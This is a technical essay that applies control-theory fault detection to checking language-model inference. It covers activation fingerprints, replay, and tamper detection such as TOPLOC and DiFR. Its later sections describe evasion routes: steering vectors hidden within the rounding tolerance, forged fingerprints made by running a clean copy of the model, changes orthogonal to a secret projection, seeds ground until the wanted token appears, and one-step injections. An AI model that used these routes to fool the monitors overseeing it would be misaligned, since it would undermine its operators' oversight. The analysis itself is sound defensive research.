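None of the seven residuals reaches 0.3, but the sum passes 0.5 at the last one. A second sum with the signs reversed can detect negative biases. Using both sums is about twice as fast as the single-sample rule and, by a standard approximation, produces a false alarm about once in 4,600 samples, less than a tenth as often. The sums are faster only if the fault lasts. A single bad reading with a residual of 0.45 would trigger the single-sample rule immediately but add only 0.375 to the sum.

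### How an observer absorbs a fault

With L = 0.4, the monitor will probably never detect the same bias. The first faulty residual still averages 0.15. The observer then raises its speed estimate by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, so the next residual averages only 0.09. The following two average 0.06 and 0.045, and the averages eventually level off at 0.03, by which point the estimated speed is 0.12 too high. Only the first two averages are above the cumulative sum's allowance, and together they add 0.09 to the sum before it starts to fall again.

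For a model x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k), the share of a constant sensor bias that remains in the residual is

(1 − a) / (1 − a + L)

With a = 0.9 and L = 0.4, this is 20%. A larger gain corrects a wrong starting estimate sooner, but it also removes more of the fault from the residual. The parity relation has a similar weakness. The bias contributes only 0.15 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.015 to its second faulty residual, because the previous reading has the same bias.

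| Method | Average residual at the first faulty sample | Average residual in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the known start and inputs | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Parity relation | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Observer with L = 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Chow made the same comparison for a monitor that predicts a vehicle's speed from its accelerometer. In this case, a = 1 because the new speed is the old speed plus the measured change. A bias in the speed sensor disappears from the parity residual after one step and from the observer's residual gradually, but it stays in the residual if the prediction uses the speed sensor only at the start.

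Without correction, prediction errors accumulate. Suppose the road gives the vehicle random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step. With a = 0.9, the effect of each push fades, and the prediction error levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.23, more than twice the sensor noise. With a = 1, the standard deviation of the error grows without limit. Chow therefore recommends this method when the accumulated noise is small, or with regular restarts from a fresh reading.

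Beard recognized that a good state estimator is rarely a good fault detector, because an estimator should suppress every error as far as possible, while a detector should make the errors caused by particular faults stand out. The same equations can do either job, depending on the gain.

### Ignoring disturbances

A gust of wind can push an aircraft's readings away from the prediction as much as a broken sensor can. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, writes the readings as a sum of four effects:

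y = G_u u + G_d d + G_f f + G_w w

The four signals are the known inputs u, the disturbances d, the faults f and the noise w. Each G turns one signal into its effect on the readings y. Varga's *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2018) gives wind turbulence as a typical disturbance. The engineer looks for a combination of y and u in which the inputs and disturbances cancel exactly, whatever their size, but every fault still has some effect.

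Suppose two sensors should give the same reading and an unknown disturbance adds the same amount to both. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the disturbance, but a fault in either sensor alone still changes the difference. This comparison can't detect a fault that adds the same amount to both readings.

Varga's condition for when a fault is detectable generalises this example:

rank[G_d G_f] > rank G_d

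A fault can be detected only if it changes the readings in a way that no combination of disturbances could. This is usually true if there are more sensors than independent disturbances. If the only sensor is subject to a completely unknown disturbance, that disturbance could explain any reading, so no detector can work.

Noise generally doesn't cancel this way, so the engineer tries to make the residual respond strongly to faults and weakly to noise. Varga defines the fault-to-noise gap as the residual's response to the fault that affects it least, divided by its response to noise. Doubling this gap halves the size of the smallest fault the monitor can reliably detect.

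### Finding out which part has failed

Several residuals together can show where a fault is, as long as each depends on different parts. Chow gives an example with two sensors, one actuator (such as a motor) and three parity relations:

| Fault in | Relation using sensor 1 and the actuator | Relation using both sensors | Relation using sensor 2 and the actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | Violated | Violated | Holds |
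| Sensor 2 | Holds | Violated | Violated |
| Actuator | Violated | Holds | Violated |

If only one part has failed, the pattern of violated relations identifies it, but the full pattern can take more than one step to appear. A fault in sensor 2 violates the third relation immediately but the second only one step later, because the second uses the sensor's previous reading. A monitor that decides before then could wrongly attribute the fault to the actuator.

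The filters of Beard and of Jones (1973), in *Failure detection in linear systems*, use geometry for the same purpose. With several sensors, the residual is a vector, so it has a direction. According to Chow, the engineer chooses the filter gain so that a particular actuator fault always moves the residual along one fixed line, regardless of the fault's size or how it changes over time. A sensor fault generally keeps the residual within a plane. The engineer can then identify the type of fault from the residual's direction.

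The method can work even when the engineer doesn't know the exact equations. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (Jung, 2019) simulated two connected water tanks and trained seven small neural networks on fault-free data to predict sensor readings. Each network's structure was based on only some of the tanks' equations. A leak in the first tank clearly changed two of the seven residuals. Their networks shared only the equations for the first tank's water balance and its outflow sensor, which narrowed the search to those two places, one of which was correct. A third residual should also have reacted but didn't, perhaps because its network was too inaccurate.

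Li, Ding and colleagues (2022) point out in *Control theoretically explainable application of autoencoder methods to fault detection* that a flexible network can also learn the disturbances in its training data as part of the machine's normal behaviour. It then detects fewer faults.

### Attacks that leave the residual unchanged

An attacker, unlike a broken sensor, can adapt to the monitor. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013) showed that an attack on a linear system is undetectable if the system could have produced exactly the same readings without an attack, possibly from a different starting state. This result applies to every monitor that uses only the model, the known inputs and the readings, however much computation it does.

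Suppose an attacker can change both the vehicle's engine input and its speedometer readings. The vehicle is cruising at 10 when the attacker starts adding 1 to the input at every step. Its true speed rises to 11, then 11.9, then 12.71, and approaches 20. The attacker knows the model, so they can calculate the extra speed and subtract it from each reading. The speedometer still shows 10 plus the usual noise. The residual is the same as it would have been without the attack, so applying a threshold or cumulative sum to it can't detect the attack.

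An attacker who controls only the speedometer has fewer options. They could add an error that starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per step, which makes the readings exactly match those of a vehicle that started 1 unit faster. The monitor can't detect this error unless it has the true starting speed to predict from, in which case the first residual is about 1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

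Replaying old sensor data requires less knowledge. The attacker records the readings while the machine runs normally, then feeds the recording to the monitor while doing damage. *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) showed that for some control systems the alarm rate during a replay settles at the ordinary false-alarm rate. The recorded readings are genuine, so they have the right statistics, and the observer adjusts to them.

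Their remedy is to add a small random signal to the control input and keep it secret from the attacker. The monitor uses the signal in its predictions. Recorded readings differ from genuine ones because they contain the response to an old signal rather than the current one. Beard had mentioned using low-power test signals to help find faults, but here the signal must also be unpredictable.

If the controller adds a random signal with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the vehicle's input, the residual of a genuine reading is still just the sensor noise. During a replay, the residual also contains the responses to the old and current signals, which raises its standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.34. It then exceeds the threshold of 0.3 in about 38% of samples, compared with 0.27% normally. The added signal also makes the vehicle's speed vary by about 0.23 around its target. A weaker signal would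 disturb the vehicle less but take longer to reveal a replay. The protection fails if the attacker can read the current signal, because they can then add the right response to the recording.

All these calculations also need a computer that works properly. Beard assumed that the data processing was completely reliable and that faults occurred only in the machine being monitored. That assumption may not hold for a language model's monitor if it runs on the same hardware as the model.

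## Can this method be applied to a language model?

The equations of fault detection apply almost term by term to a language model, because it has a recorded input, a state that changes at each step and an output.

| Fault detection | Vehicle example | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input u | Engine command | Recorded tokens |
| System model (A and B) | 90% of the old speed plus the command | The weights and the program that applies them |
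| State x | Speed | Activations and KV cache, or recurrent memory |
| Output y | Speedometer reading | Scores for the next token (logits) and the token drawn |
| Noise | Error in the speedometer | Rounding differences between runs |

Wilson and Akrout (2026) give much the same mapping in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*. Their state is the full set of activations. The transformer's forward pass updates this state from one token to the next, and sampling produces the output from it.

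Unlike the vehicle, a language model receives each output as its next input, so a fault that changes one token also changes the later inputs. This doesn't interfere with a monitor that uses the recorded tokens as the model's inputs, including any the fault changed.

Access to the state also differs, because engineers usually have to estimate a machine's state from a few sensors, while the company running a language model can read every activation. Users see only the text. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether the text is enough to work out the state, a property that control engineers call observability. They proved that the text is enough when the whole input is visible, but their experiments showed that it isn't when the operator puts a hidden system prompt (standing instructions) before the user's text. With 100 different one-token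 system prompts, up to 35% of the state trajectories in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B produced identical text.

They also replaced the system prompt with an optimised vector that matched no token. LLaMA-2-7B then answered a question about the dangers of language models with the same first sentence as in a normal run, but went on to recommend a suspicious link. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on an old consumer GPU. Nobody reading the first sentence could have noticed the change, so a monitor has to read the state itself. Its residual is

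r_t = D(ŝ_t, s̄_t)

where ŝ_t is the observed state, s̄_t the state that the monitor expects from the tokens, and D a measure of how much they differ.

### Where the expected state comes from

A monitor can replay the recorded tokens through trusted weights. The expected state is then s_t itself, and D can be the ordinary distance between two vectors. *BitFlipScope* (2025) analyses bit-flip faults by comparing a clean run with a faulty one. If block k of the network is faulty, the two runs agree until that block. The difference δ then passes through the later blocks as

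δ_{ℓ+1} = δ_ℓ + J_ℓ δ_ℓ

where J_ℓ describes how block ℓ responds to a small change. The layer at which the difference first appears therefore shows where the fault is. A replay depends on the reference weights, the token record and the computer that does the second run. An attacker who swaps the cache and edits the record to match leaves no residual.

A monitor can avoid a second run by recording activations during normal use and checking whether new ones fall in the same range. This assumes that the recorded runs were clean and that current texts resemble them. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks a model's hidden states as it generates text and looks for a sustained drift from benign towards malicious regions. It is meant to catch jailbreaks, which work through the prompt, so an alarm doesn't mean that anyone has altered the state. Conversely, a cache copied from another ordinary conversation may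 look normal and raise no alarm.

A statistical expectation can also come from another layer of the same run. *FATE* (2026), a method for finding visual defects, learns to predict a later block's state from an earlier one's and uses one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual states as its residual. This resembles a parity relation across layers instead of time steps. In a language model, a steering vector added between the two blocks would disturb the relation, but one added before the earlier block might not, because both states would then contain its effect.

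The third source is the meaning of the state. A program translates the activations into words, and a person or another program judges whether the model's text accounts for those words. If someone adds the "all caps" vector while the model reads a lowercase recipe, the translation might mention capital letters, which nothing in the recipe explains. D is then a judgement about meaning, and the monitor relies on both the translation and the judge being accurate. The judge must also allow for legitimate ideas that aren't in the text yet, such as "Paris" just before the model writes it.

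### What is easier and harder than in a machine

Chow recommended building residuals on exact relations, and in a language model every relation is exact apart from rounding. The monitor also has the starting state, because the cache is empty before the first token, and a record of every input. Unlike the vehicle, a language model has no random disturbances, so a monitor can predict the model's state from the start of the text without an observer.

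The monitor has to start from the tokens. If it instead computed the next token's state from the stored cache and compared the result with the model's, it would miss an altered cache, because both computations would use the altered version. The residual would be zero for much the same reason that an observer absorbs a sensor bias.

Nonlinearity makes other parts of the method harder to transfer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) treats text generation as a dynamical system in which attention can amplify small disturbances. A replay reuses the recorded tokens, so the two runs can't choose different words, but small numerical differences can still grow inside the network. According to *BitFlipScope*, block ℓ multiplies the size of a small difference by at most 1 + L_ℓ, where L_ℓ measures the block's sensitivity. If L_ℓ were 0.1 in each of 30 layers, a difference could grow about 17-fold (1.1³⁰). Rounding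 errors can grow in the same way as differences caused by tampering, so the tolerance ε may have to differ between layers.

Engineers often handle nonlinear machines by approximating them with linear equations near a normal operating point. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) does this for the way a model's internal state changes from layer to layer, but each approximation holds only near the states that one prompt produces. A filter tuned for one prompt may therefore be wrong for the next.

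The number of dimensions is a problem for statistical tests. A residual-stream vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the monitor would have to estimate about 8.4 million distinct covariance entries from clean runs. The chi-squared threshold also assumes Gaussian noise, and there is no reason to expect rounding differences to be Gaussian. A monitor based on statistics would also have to treat ordinary variation between inputs, such as a recipe and a legal contract, as noise.

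Finally, the attacker may know how the monitor works. For a language model, the direct counterpart of Pasqualetti and colleagues' result is that a monitor that reads the state but not the tokens can't detect a tampered state if some other prompt would have produced it. An attacker can also search for a harmful change that stays within a statistical monitor's normal range. If the attacker can't edit the record, replay limits undetected changes to those within ε.

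### Recovering the text from the state

A replay can reveal a swapped state only if different texts produce different states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in transformers they almost surely do. If s and s′ are two different prompts, r the state at the last token and θ the trained weights, then with probability one

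s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is injective. The proof assumes smooth components, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The argument uses the squared distance between the two states, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². Because the model's components are real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), either h is zero for every choice of weights or its zeros take up no volume, much as a non-zero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of making h zero. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can't shrink a region with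 volume into one with no volume. Someone could still build an exception deliberately, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding.

The researchers also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

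Their algorithm, SipIt, uses this property to recover a prompt from its states. It needs the states at every position in one layer. For "The capital of France is", it tries tokens in the first position until one, which should be "The", reproduces the first state. It keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. With T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials, and a gradient-guided search usually needs far fewer. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

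*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) shows how to check such a search for errors. The paper's slower method chooses a token, then measures how closely that token reproduces the observed GPT-2 state. The accumulated mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts but rose by roughly ten orders of magnitude after a wrong token. This mismatch is a residual, although the researchers used it to find recovery errors, not tampering. An altered state could produce the same jump, because no token would reproduce that state.

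### Why recovery is a weak tamper test

The theorem guarantees that a state swapped in from another prompt differs from s_t, but it sets no minimum for the difference. If ε were 0.01 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states that Nikolaou and colleagues found would count as the same state.

Low precision can remove the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of several models in 4 bits and found no collisions, but the activations could still take many values. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the activations themselves and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. In longer prompts, each differing token also put less distance between the pairs that were hardest to separate. These results matter for servers that store their caches in 4 bits, though von Strauss tested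 only the state at the last token, not the whole cache.

There may also be no prompt that produces an altered state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces a given steered state. GPT-2 has about 3.2 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts (50,257⁵), but their states are a finite number of points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them will almost never land exactly on another. Even if an attacker designs the vector to reproduce another prompt's state at one position, the states will almost surely differ at the next.

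In tests on three models of up to about a billion parameters, SipIt recovered the prompts from unaltered states. When the states were steered with a vector that suppressed refusals or one that produced an "evil" persona, it failed at the first token every time because no candidate matched. Accepting the nearest token instead of an exact match mostly recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering.

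A monitor that compared only the recovered text with the record would therefore miss the steering. Suppose the closest alternative token gives a state 2 units from the honest one, rounding moves states by 0.01, and the steering vector has length 0.8. The altered state is still nearest to the honest one, so SipIt with nearest-token matching returns the recorded text. SipIt's robustness theorem guarantees this whenever the disturbance is less than half the smallest gap between candidates, and half the gap is 1 unit here. The evidence of tampering is the distance of 0.8 between the altered state and the honest one, which is 80 times the rounding error.

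That distance is ‖ŝ_t − s_t‖, and a replay gives it directly with much less compute. On Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt took an average of 549 seconds for ten tokens, while a replay takes a single pass through the network. Recovering the text is more useful when the record is missing or someone may have edited it.

A state that doesn't exactly match any prompt isn't proof of tampering either, because rounding also keeps untampered states from matching exactly. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state can come to one produced by an ordinary prompt. But one of their experiments suggests that steering differs from a jailbreak with the same visible effect. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, but its states moved further from the steered ones.

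### Monitors that borrow the method

Most published systems that apply these ideas to language models monitor observable behaviour, not activations. Wilson and Akrout's detector is one of them, although activations appear in its equations. It uses a separate embedding model to convert the finished answer into a series of vectors. Two linear models, one fitted to factual answers and the other to false ones, each predict every vector from the one before. The detector classifies a new answer by which of the two predicts its vectors better. It is designed to detect false statements, which an unaltered language model can also produce.

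*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent that answers questions by searching for documents. At each step, the monitor compares a vector summarising the agent's reasoning with an embedding of the passage that the search tool returns. Neither vector consists of a language model's activations. The innovation is one minus their cosine similarity. The monitor squares it, divides by its normal variance, averages the last three values and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the 95th percentile of normal runs.

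In 120 test episodes of 30 steps each, the search tool received a query belonging to a different question, starting at step 5. The monitor detected this in 79.2% of episodes, after an average of 7.81 steps, but the agent returned to normal in only 3% of the detected cases. An agent without the recovery mechanism adapted to the wrong passages, so its innovation shrank while its state moved away from the original question, much as an observer absorbs a fault. The monitor raised an alarm in only 7% of that agent's episodes. The difference in alarm rates is hard to interpret because recovery starts only after an alarm, so the two agents should have behaved alike until then.

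Kalman World Models, which Kiruluta (2026), in *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry*, proposes, do use activations. They treat a transformer's hidden state h as an uncertain estimate and each token as a measurement:

h ← h + K(e_y − p)

Here p is the list of predicted token probabilities, e_y is a list with 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others, and K is the Kalman gain. Kiruluta tested a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text. On normal text its perplexity was 88.4, compared with 88.7 for a model trained with the standard Adam method. When the test text had missing tokens and an altered vocabulary, perplexity rose to 98.2 and 110.3 respectively. The two models also differed in how they were trained, so correcting the activations may explain only part of the difference.

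This system corrects activations but raises no alarms. Its innovation would be a poor tamper alarm for text the model writes itself. Suppose an untampered state gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. The innovation for "Paris" is 0.1 when the program draws "Paris" and −0.9 when it draws "Lyon", so its average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If an attacker reverses the probabilities, the average is still zero, because the program now draws from the altered probabilities. The correction also moves the state away from s_t, so an operator using it would have to include it in F.

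*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) combines prediction with cumulative sums. The monitor uses only an agent's observable behavior: its output, the uncertainty of its tokens, and details such as which tool it called and how long the call took. A reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random weights, retains information about earlier steps. Dubey fits only a linear output layer to predict the next step, using data from healthy runs. The prediction errors feed into cumulative sums like the one that detected the speedometer's bias, with one sum for each of the three types of data. The monitor uses the largest sum.

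Dubey collected 2,823 episodes from several models and agent frameworks. Across nine sets of real runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops, but at most 20% of cases in which an agent received the wrong document. The reservoir's sums again took time to build up. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than that of a simple distance measure without memory when three or fewer steps followed the fault, and 40 points higher when at least nine did.

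The monitor also had to be calibrated to what was normal for each deployment. After calibration on a Qwen model, it had an AUROC of 0.527 on a Llama model doing the same task and raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885. On another project's data, the AUROC was 0.745, but the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Dubey accepts that activations would work better for anyone who has access to them.

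A simpler check did better on some of the same episodes. It used the tool results an agent had received to recalculate the total the agent had reported. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. The simpler check also needed no threshold and no healthy runs to learn from.

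## Can the state be checked by recomputing it from the input?

Just as Dubey's simpler check recalculated an agent's total, a replay recalculates a model's internal state from the recorded tokens.

### How a replay works

1. While the model answers, the server logs every token and a fingerprint, which is a short summary of some of the activations.
2. Later, a trusted computer runs the intended weights on the logged tokens.
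3. It makes the same kind of fingerprint from its own activations and measures how far apart the two fingerprints are.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the operator has set using clean runs.

The server logs a fingerprint of the activations because storing them in full would take too much space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that the activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 70B for 100,000 texts of 4,096 tokens would fill 6.7 terabytes.

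Replaying generated text is faster than generating it, because the trusted computer already has all the tokens and can process them in one pass, like a prompt. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to ten times. But processing the prompt takes as long as before, and most prompts are longer than the replies. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) quotes averages of 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 generated tokens for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. If a generated token takes five times as much computing time as a prompt token, the original run takes 5,400 + 5 × 600 = 8,400 units and the replay 6,000, or 71% as much. Few operators would accept that much extra computing for every request, so most proposals replay only a sample.

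### Fingerprints of activations

TOPLOC makes one fingerprint of the last layer's activations for every 32 generated tokens. It uses the 128 largest values, because rounding affects small values most. The server fits a polynomial through these values, with position as x and value as y. With only two values, say 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7, the polynomial would be the line y = 2x − 1. Storing its two coefficients takes less space than storing both positions and both values. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic, so the polynomial adds no rounding errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fingerprint is 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full activations.

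The verifier finds the largest values in its own replay, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with its own values. A bfloat16 number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds the remaining digits. TOPLOC rejects the run if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

In tests on different GPUs and attention implementations, at most 28 exponents differed between honest runs. At least 125 differed when the server used the wrong model, and at least 67 when someone added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos. TOPLOC classified every run correctly, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same error statistics. They expect small prompt changes and slight retraining to be much harder to detect.

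Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compress the activations with a random projection, a method they call Activation-DiFR. The server and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same matrix P, whose k rows are random directions at right angles to one another. If a is the server's activation vector and â the verifier's, the residual is

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

The projection multiplies distances by about √(k/D), where D is the number of entries in a. With D = 4,096 and k = 8, the factor is 0.044. A steering vector that moves the activations by 0.8 would typically move the fingerprint by 0.035, and a rounding difference of 0.01 would move it by 0.0004. The first movement is still about 80 times the second, although the fingerprint has only eight numbers.

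Karvonen and colleagues tested this on quantisation, storing numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 from just two tokens, measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache, a subtler change, took about four tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and up to 16 to 20 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. To reach an AUROC of 0.999 on the Qwen model, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token when server and verifier used the same type of GPU, and 7.25 bytes when they used different types. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes respectively.

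An intruder who knows P could try to evade the check by changing the vector a only in directions at right angles to all eight rows of P, which leaves the fingerprint the same. These directions span 4,088 dimensions. P should therefore stay secret from anyone who might alter the state, which is difficult if the suspect server has to compute the fingerprint.

### Checking the tokens instead

Token-DiFR, from the same paper, needs no activations. Many serving programs, including vLLM, choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the largest total:

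z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and g_i is the random number. A seed determines every g_i, so a verifier who knows the seed can predict the token.

Suppose the replay gives "Paris" a score of 5.0 and "Lyon" 2.8, which at temperature 1 makes "Paris" about nine times as likely. Adding the random numbers from the seed, 0.2 and 1.9, gives totals of 5.2 and 4.7, so the server should have written "Paris". If the log contains "Lyon", the Token-DiFR score is the gap between the totals, 0.5. Rounding can reverse a near-tie, but a gap much larger than the usual rounding differences needs another explanation.

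Over 98% of tokens match in honest runs. Most tokens also match when the server has a minor fault, so the method averages the scores of many tokens. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. It also detected wrong seeds, and it usually detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

### What the tests leave open

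The TOPLOC and DiFR experiments used wrong models, hidden prompts, reduced precision, wrong sampling settings and simulated sampling bugs. None of them added a steering vector or overwrote chosen cache entries. The 8-bit cache comes closest to cache tampering, since it slightly changes every stored key and value. A steering vector strong enough to change a model's behaviour probably moves the activations further than the 8-bit cache does, in which case Activation-DiFR should detect it. But an edit to a few keys in one layer might barely affect the last layer and so escape detection.

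*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) put TOPLOC through a harder test, with random noise injected into the model and small changes to the wording of prompts, among other changes. TOPLOC's detection accuracy fell to 83%. The paper promotes a rival method, but its explanation for the drop is plausible. TOPLOC checks only the last layer and uses fixed thresholds, so it can miss changes that leave the largest final activations almost the same.

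### Rounding and exact replay

The threshold has to allow for rounding differences like those Yuan and colleagues measured, which can be large. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% with one serving program on an NVIDIA A100 GPU and 56% with another on an H100.

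That tolerance leaves room for an attacker. Shi, Huang and colleagues found in *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) that activation changes no larger than hardware noise can still ruin a model's output, and that existing checks often miss these changes or attribute them to the wrong machine. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network. The typical differences it measured between devices were only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, so an attacker would have to coordinate many tiny changes. But a computation can pass every local check and still give the wrong answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cites a mathematical construction in which small permitted deviations in each layer steer the final result.

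Cankaya argues that most of this tolerance is unnecessary. Repeated runs produced results identical to the last bit as long as the GPU model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size stayed the same, regardless of the text of other requests in the batch. The one exception was a program for reduced-precision weights that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. An operator could therefore make most runs exactly repeatable by logging the configuration and the batch size at each step.

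The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. It computed 71 million numbers for an attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, and all of them matched the GPU's exactly. With an exact replay, ε is zero and the fingerprint can be an ordinary hash, so an attacker can no longer hide a change within the rounding error.

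Processing a reply in one pass can round differently from generating it token by token, so an exact replay may have to repeat the slower token-by-token procedure. Operators can avoid this by using GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. *Vosti* (2026) verifies a serving program in advance. Under its stated assumptions, a request gives identical results regardless of how the server batches it, whether the server processes tokens together or one at a time, and whether it reuses a cache.

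Estimates of the cost of deterministic inference vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Cankaya, on Thinking Machines' programs | About 20% less throughput |
| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), on the same programs | About 61.5% overhead, or 34% after the developers of SGLang, a serving program, integrated them |
| *LLM-42* (2026) | 56% less throughput for a whole batch when one request needs determinism |
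| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on its own programs | "Minimal" overhead |

The DeepSeek figure suggests that the overhead can be low if a developer writes the programs for its own model. vLLM and SGLang offer deterministic modes, so an operator can already choose exact replay for requests where tampering would do the most harm.

### The timing problem

A replay takes the logged tokens as given, including any that tampering changed. Suppose an intruder adds a steering vector for one step, so that the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Lyon", and then removes the vector. The model may then write a whole paragraph about Lyon without further interference. The log contains "The capital of France is Lyon", and the replay computes the normal state for that text.

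The server's state differed from s_t during the steered step. Part of the difference stays in the KV cache until the server deletes it, but a change made after the last layer has stored its keys and values never reaches the cache. In either case, the only remaining evidence is a fingerprint from the steered step, or the word "Lyon" if the clean model wouldn't have sampled it. A server that fingerprints only some tokens to save space may have no fingerprint from that step.

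What the verifier can infer from "Lyon" depends on whether it knows the seed. Without the seed, it knows only that the clean model would write "Lyon" in about 10% of runs. With the seed from the earlier example, the clean model would have written "Paris", so the gap of 0.5 is evidence of interference. Averaging can hide this evidence, because a single gap of 0.5 adds less than 0.002 to the average over 300 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues detected rare sampling bugs better with scores that give more weight to rare, large gaps, and such scores should also work better for brief injections.

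If the steered model still writes "Paris", the tokens contain no evidence of the steering. The reader is unaffected at that point, but the altered cache could change later words.

### Forged fingerprints

An intruder who controls the server can generate a reply with an altered state, run the clean model over the finished text, and submit the fingerprints from the second run, which will match the replay perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call activation fingerprints a proof of "reconstructability", since they show that the clean model could process the text but not that it wrote the text.

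Requiring a fingerprint with each token doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can run a clean copy of the model alongside the altered one. Running both roughly doubles the computation, so a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model to save money would have no reason to do it, but someone who wants to change the answers might. Token-DiFR could still expose them, since the clean copy would have sampled different tokens.

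Rinberg and colleagues propose putting the verifier on a separate server with isolated hardware and software. The production server only logs its traffic, and the verification server replays it using the same seeds. The seeds should come from outside the production server, because an intruder who can choose them could try different seeds until one makes the clean model write "Lyon". If "Lyon" has a probability of 10%, this takes about ten attempts on average.

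### Committing to the activations

Replay also fails if the server can edit its records after learning which request the verifier will check. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by requiring the server to publish a hash of its activations immediately. The server cannot later produce different activations that match the hash.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into blocks of consecutive layers. The server records the activations at each boundary and sends their hashes to the customer, who later picks blocks to check. A trusted enclave, a part of a processor that the provider's other software can't tamper with, recomputes each chosen block from its recorded input without revealing the weights to the customer.

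A steering vector added inside one block makes that block's output inconsistent with its input. Later blocks still pass the check because they correctly processed the altered activations. If the model has ten blocks, a customer who checks one at random has only a 10% chance of catching the vector. A full replay from the input would show differences starting at the steered block.

Rounding is again a problem. Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors in bfloat16 were too large for a meaningful guarantee, and that using 32-bit numbers reduced them by three to four orders of magnitude.

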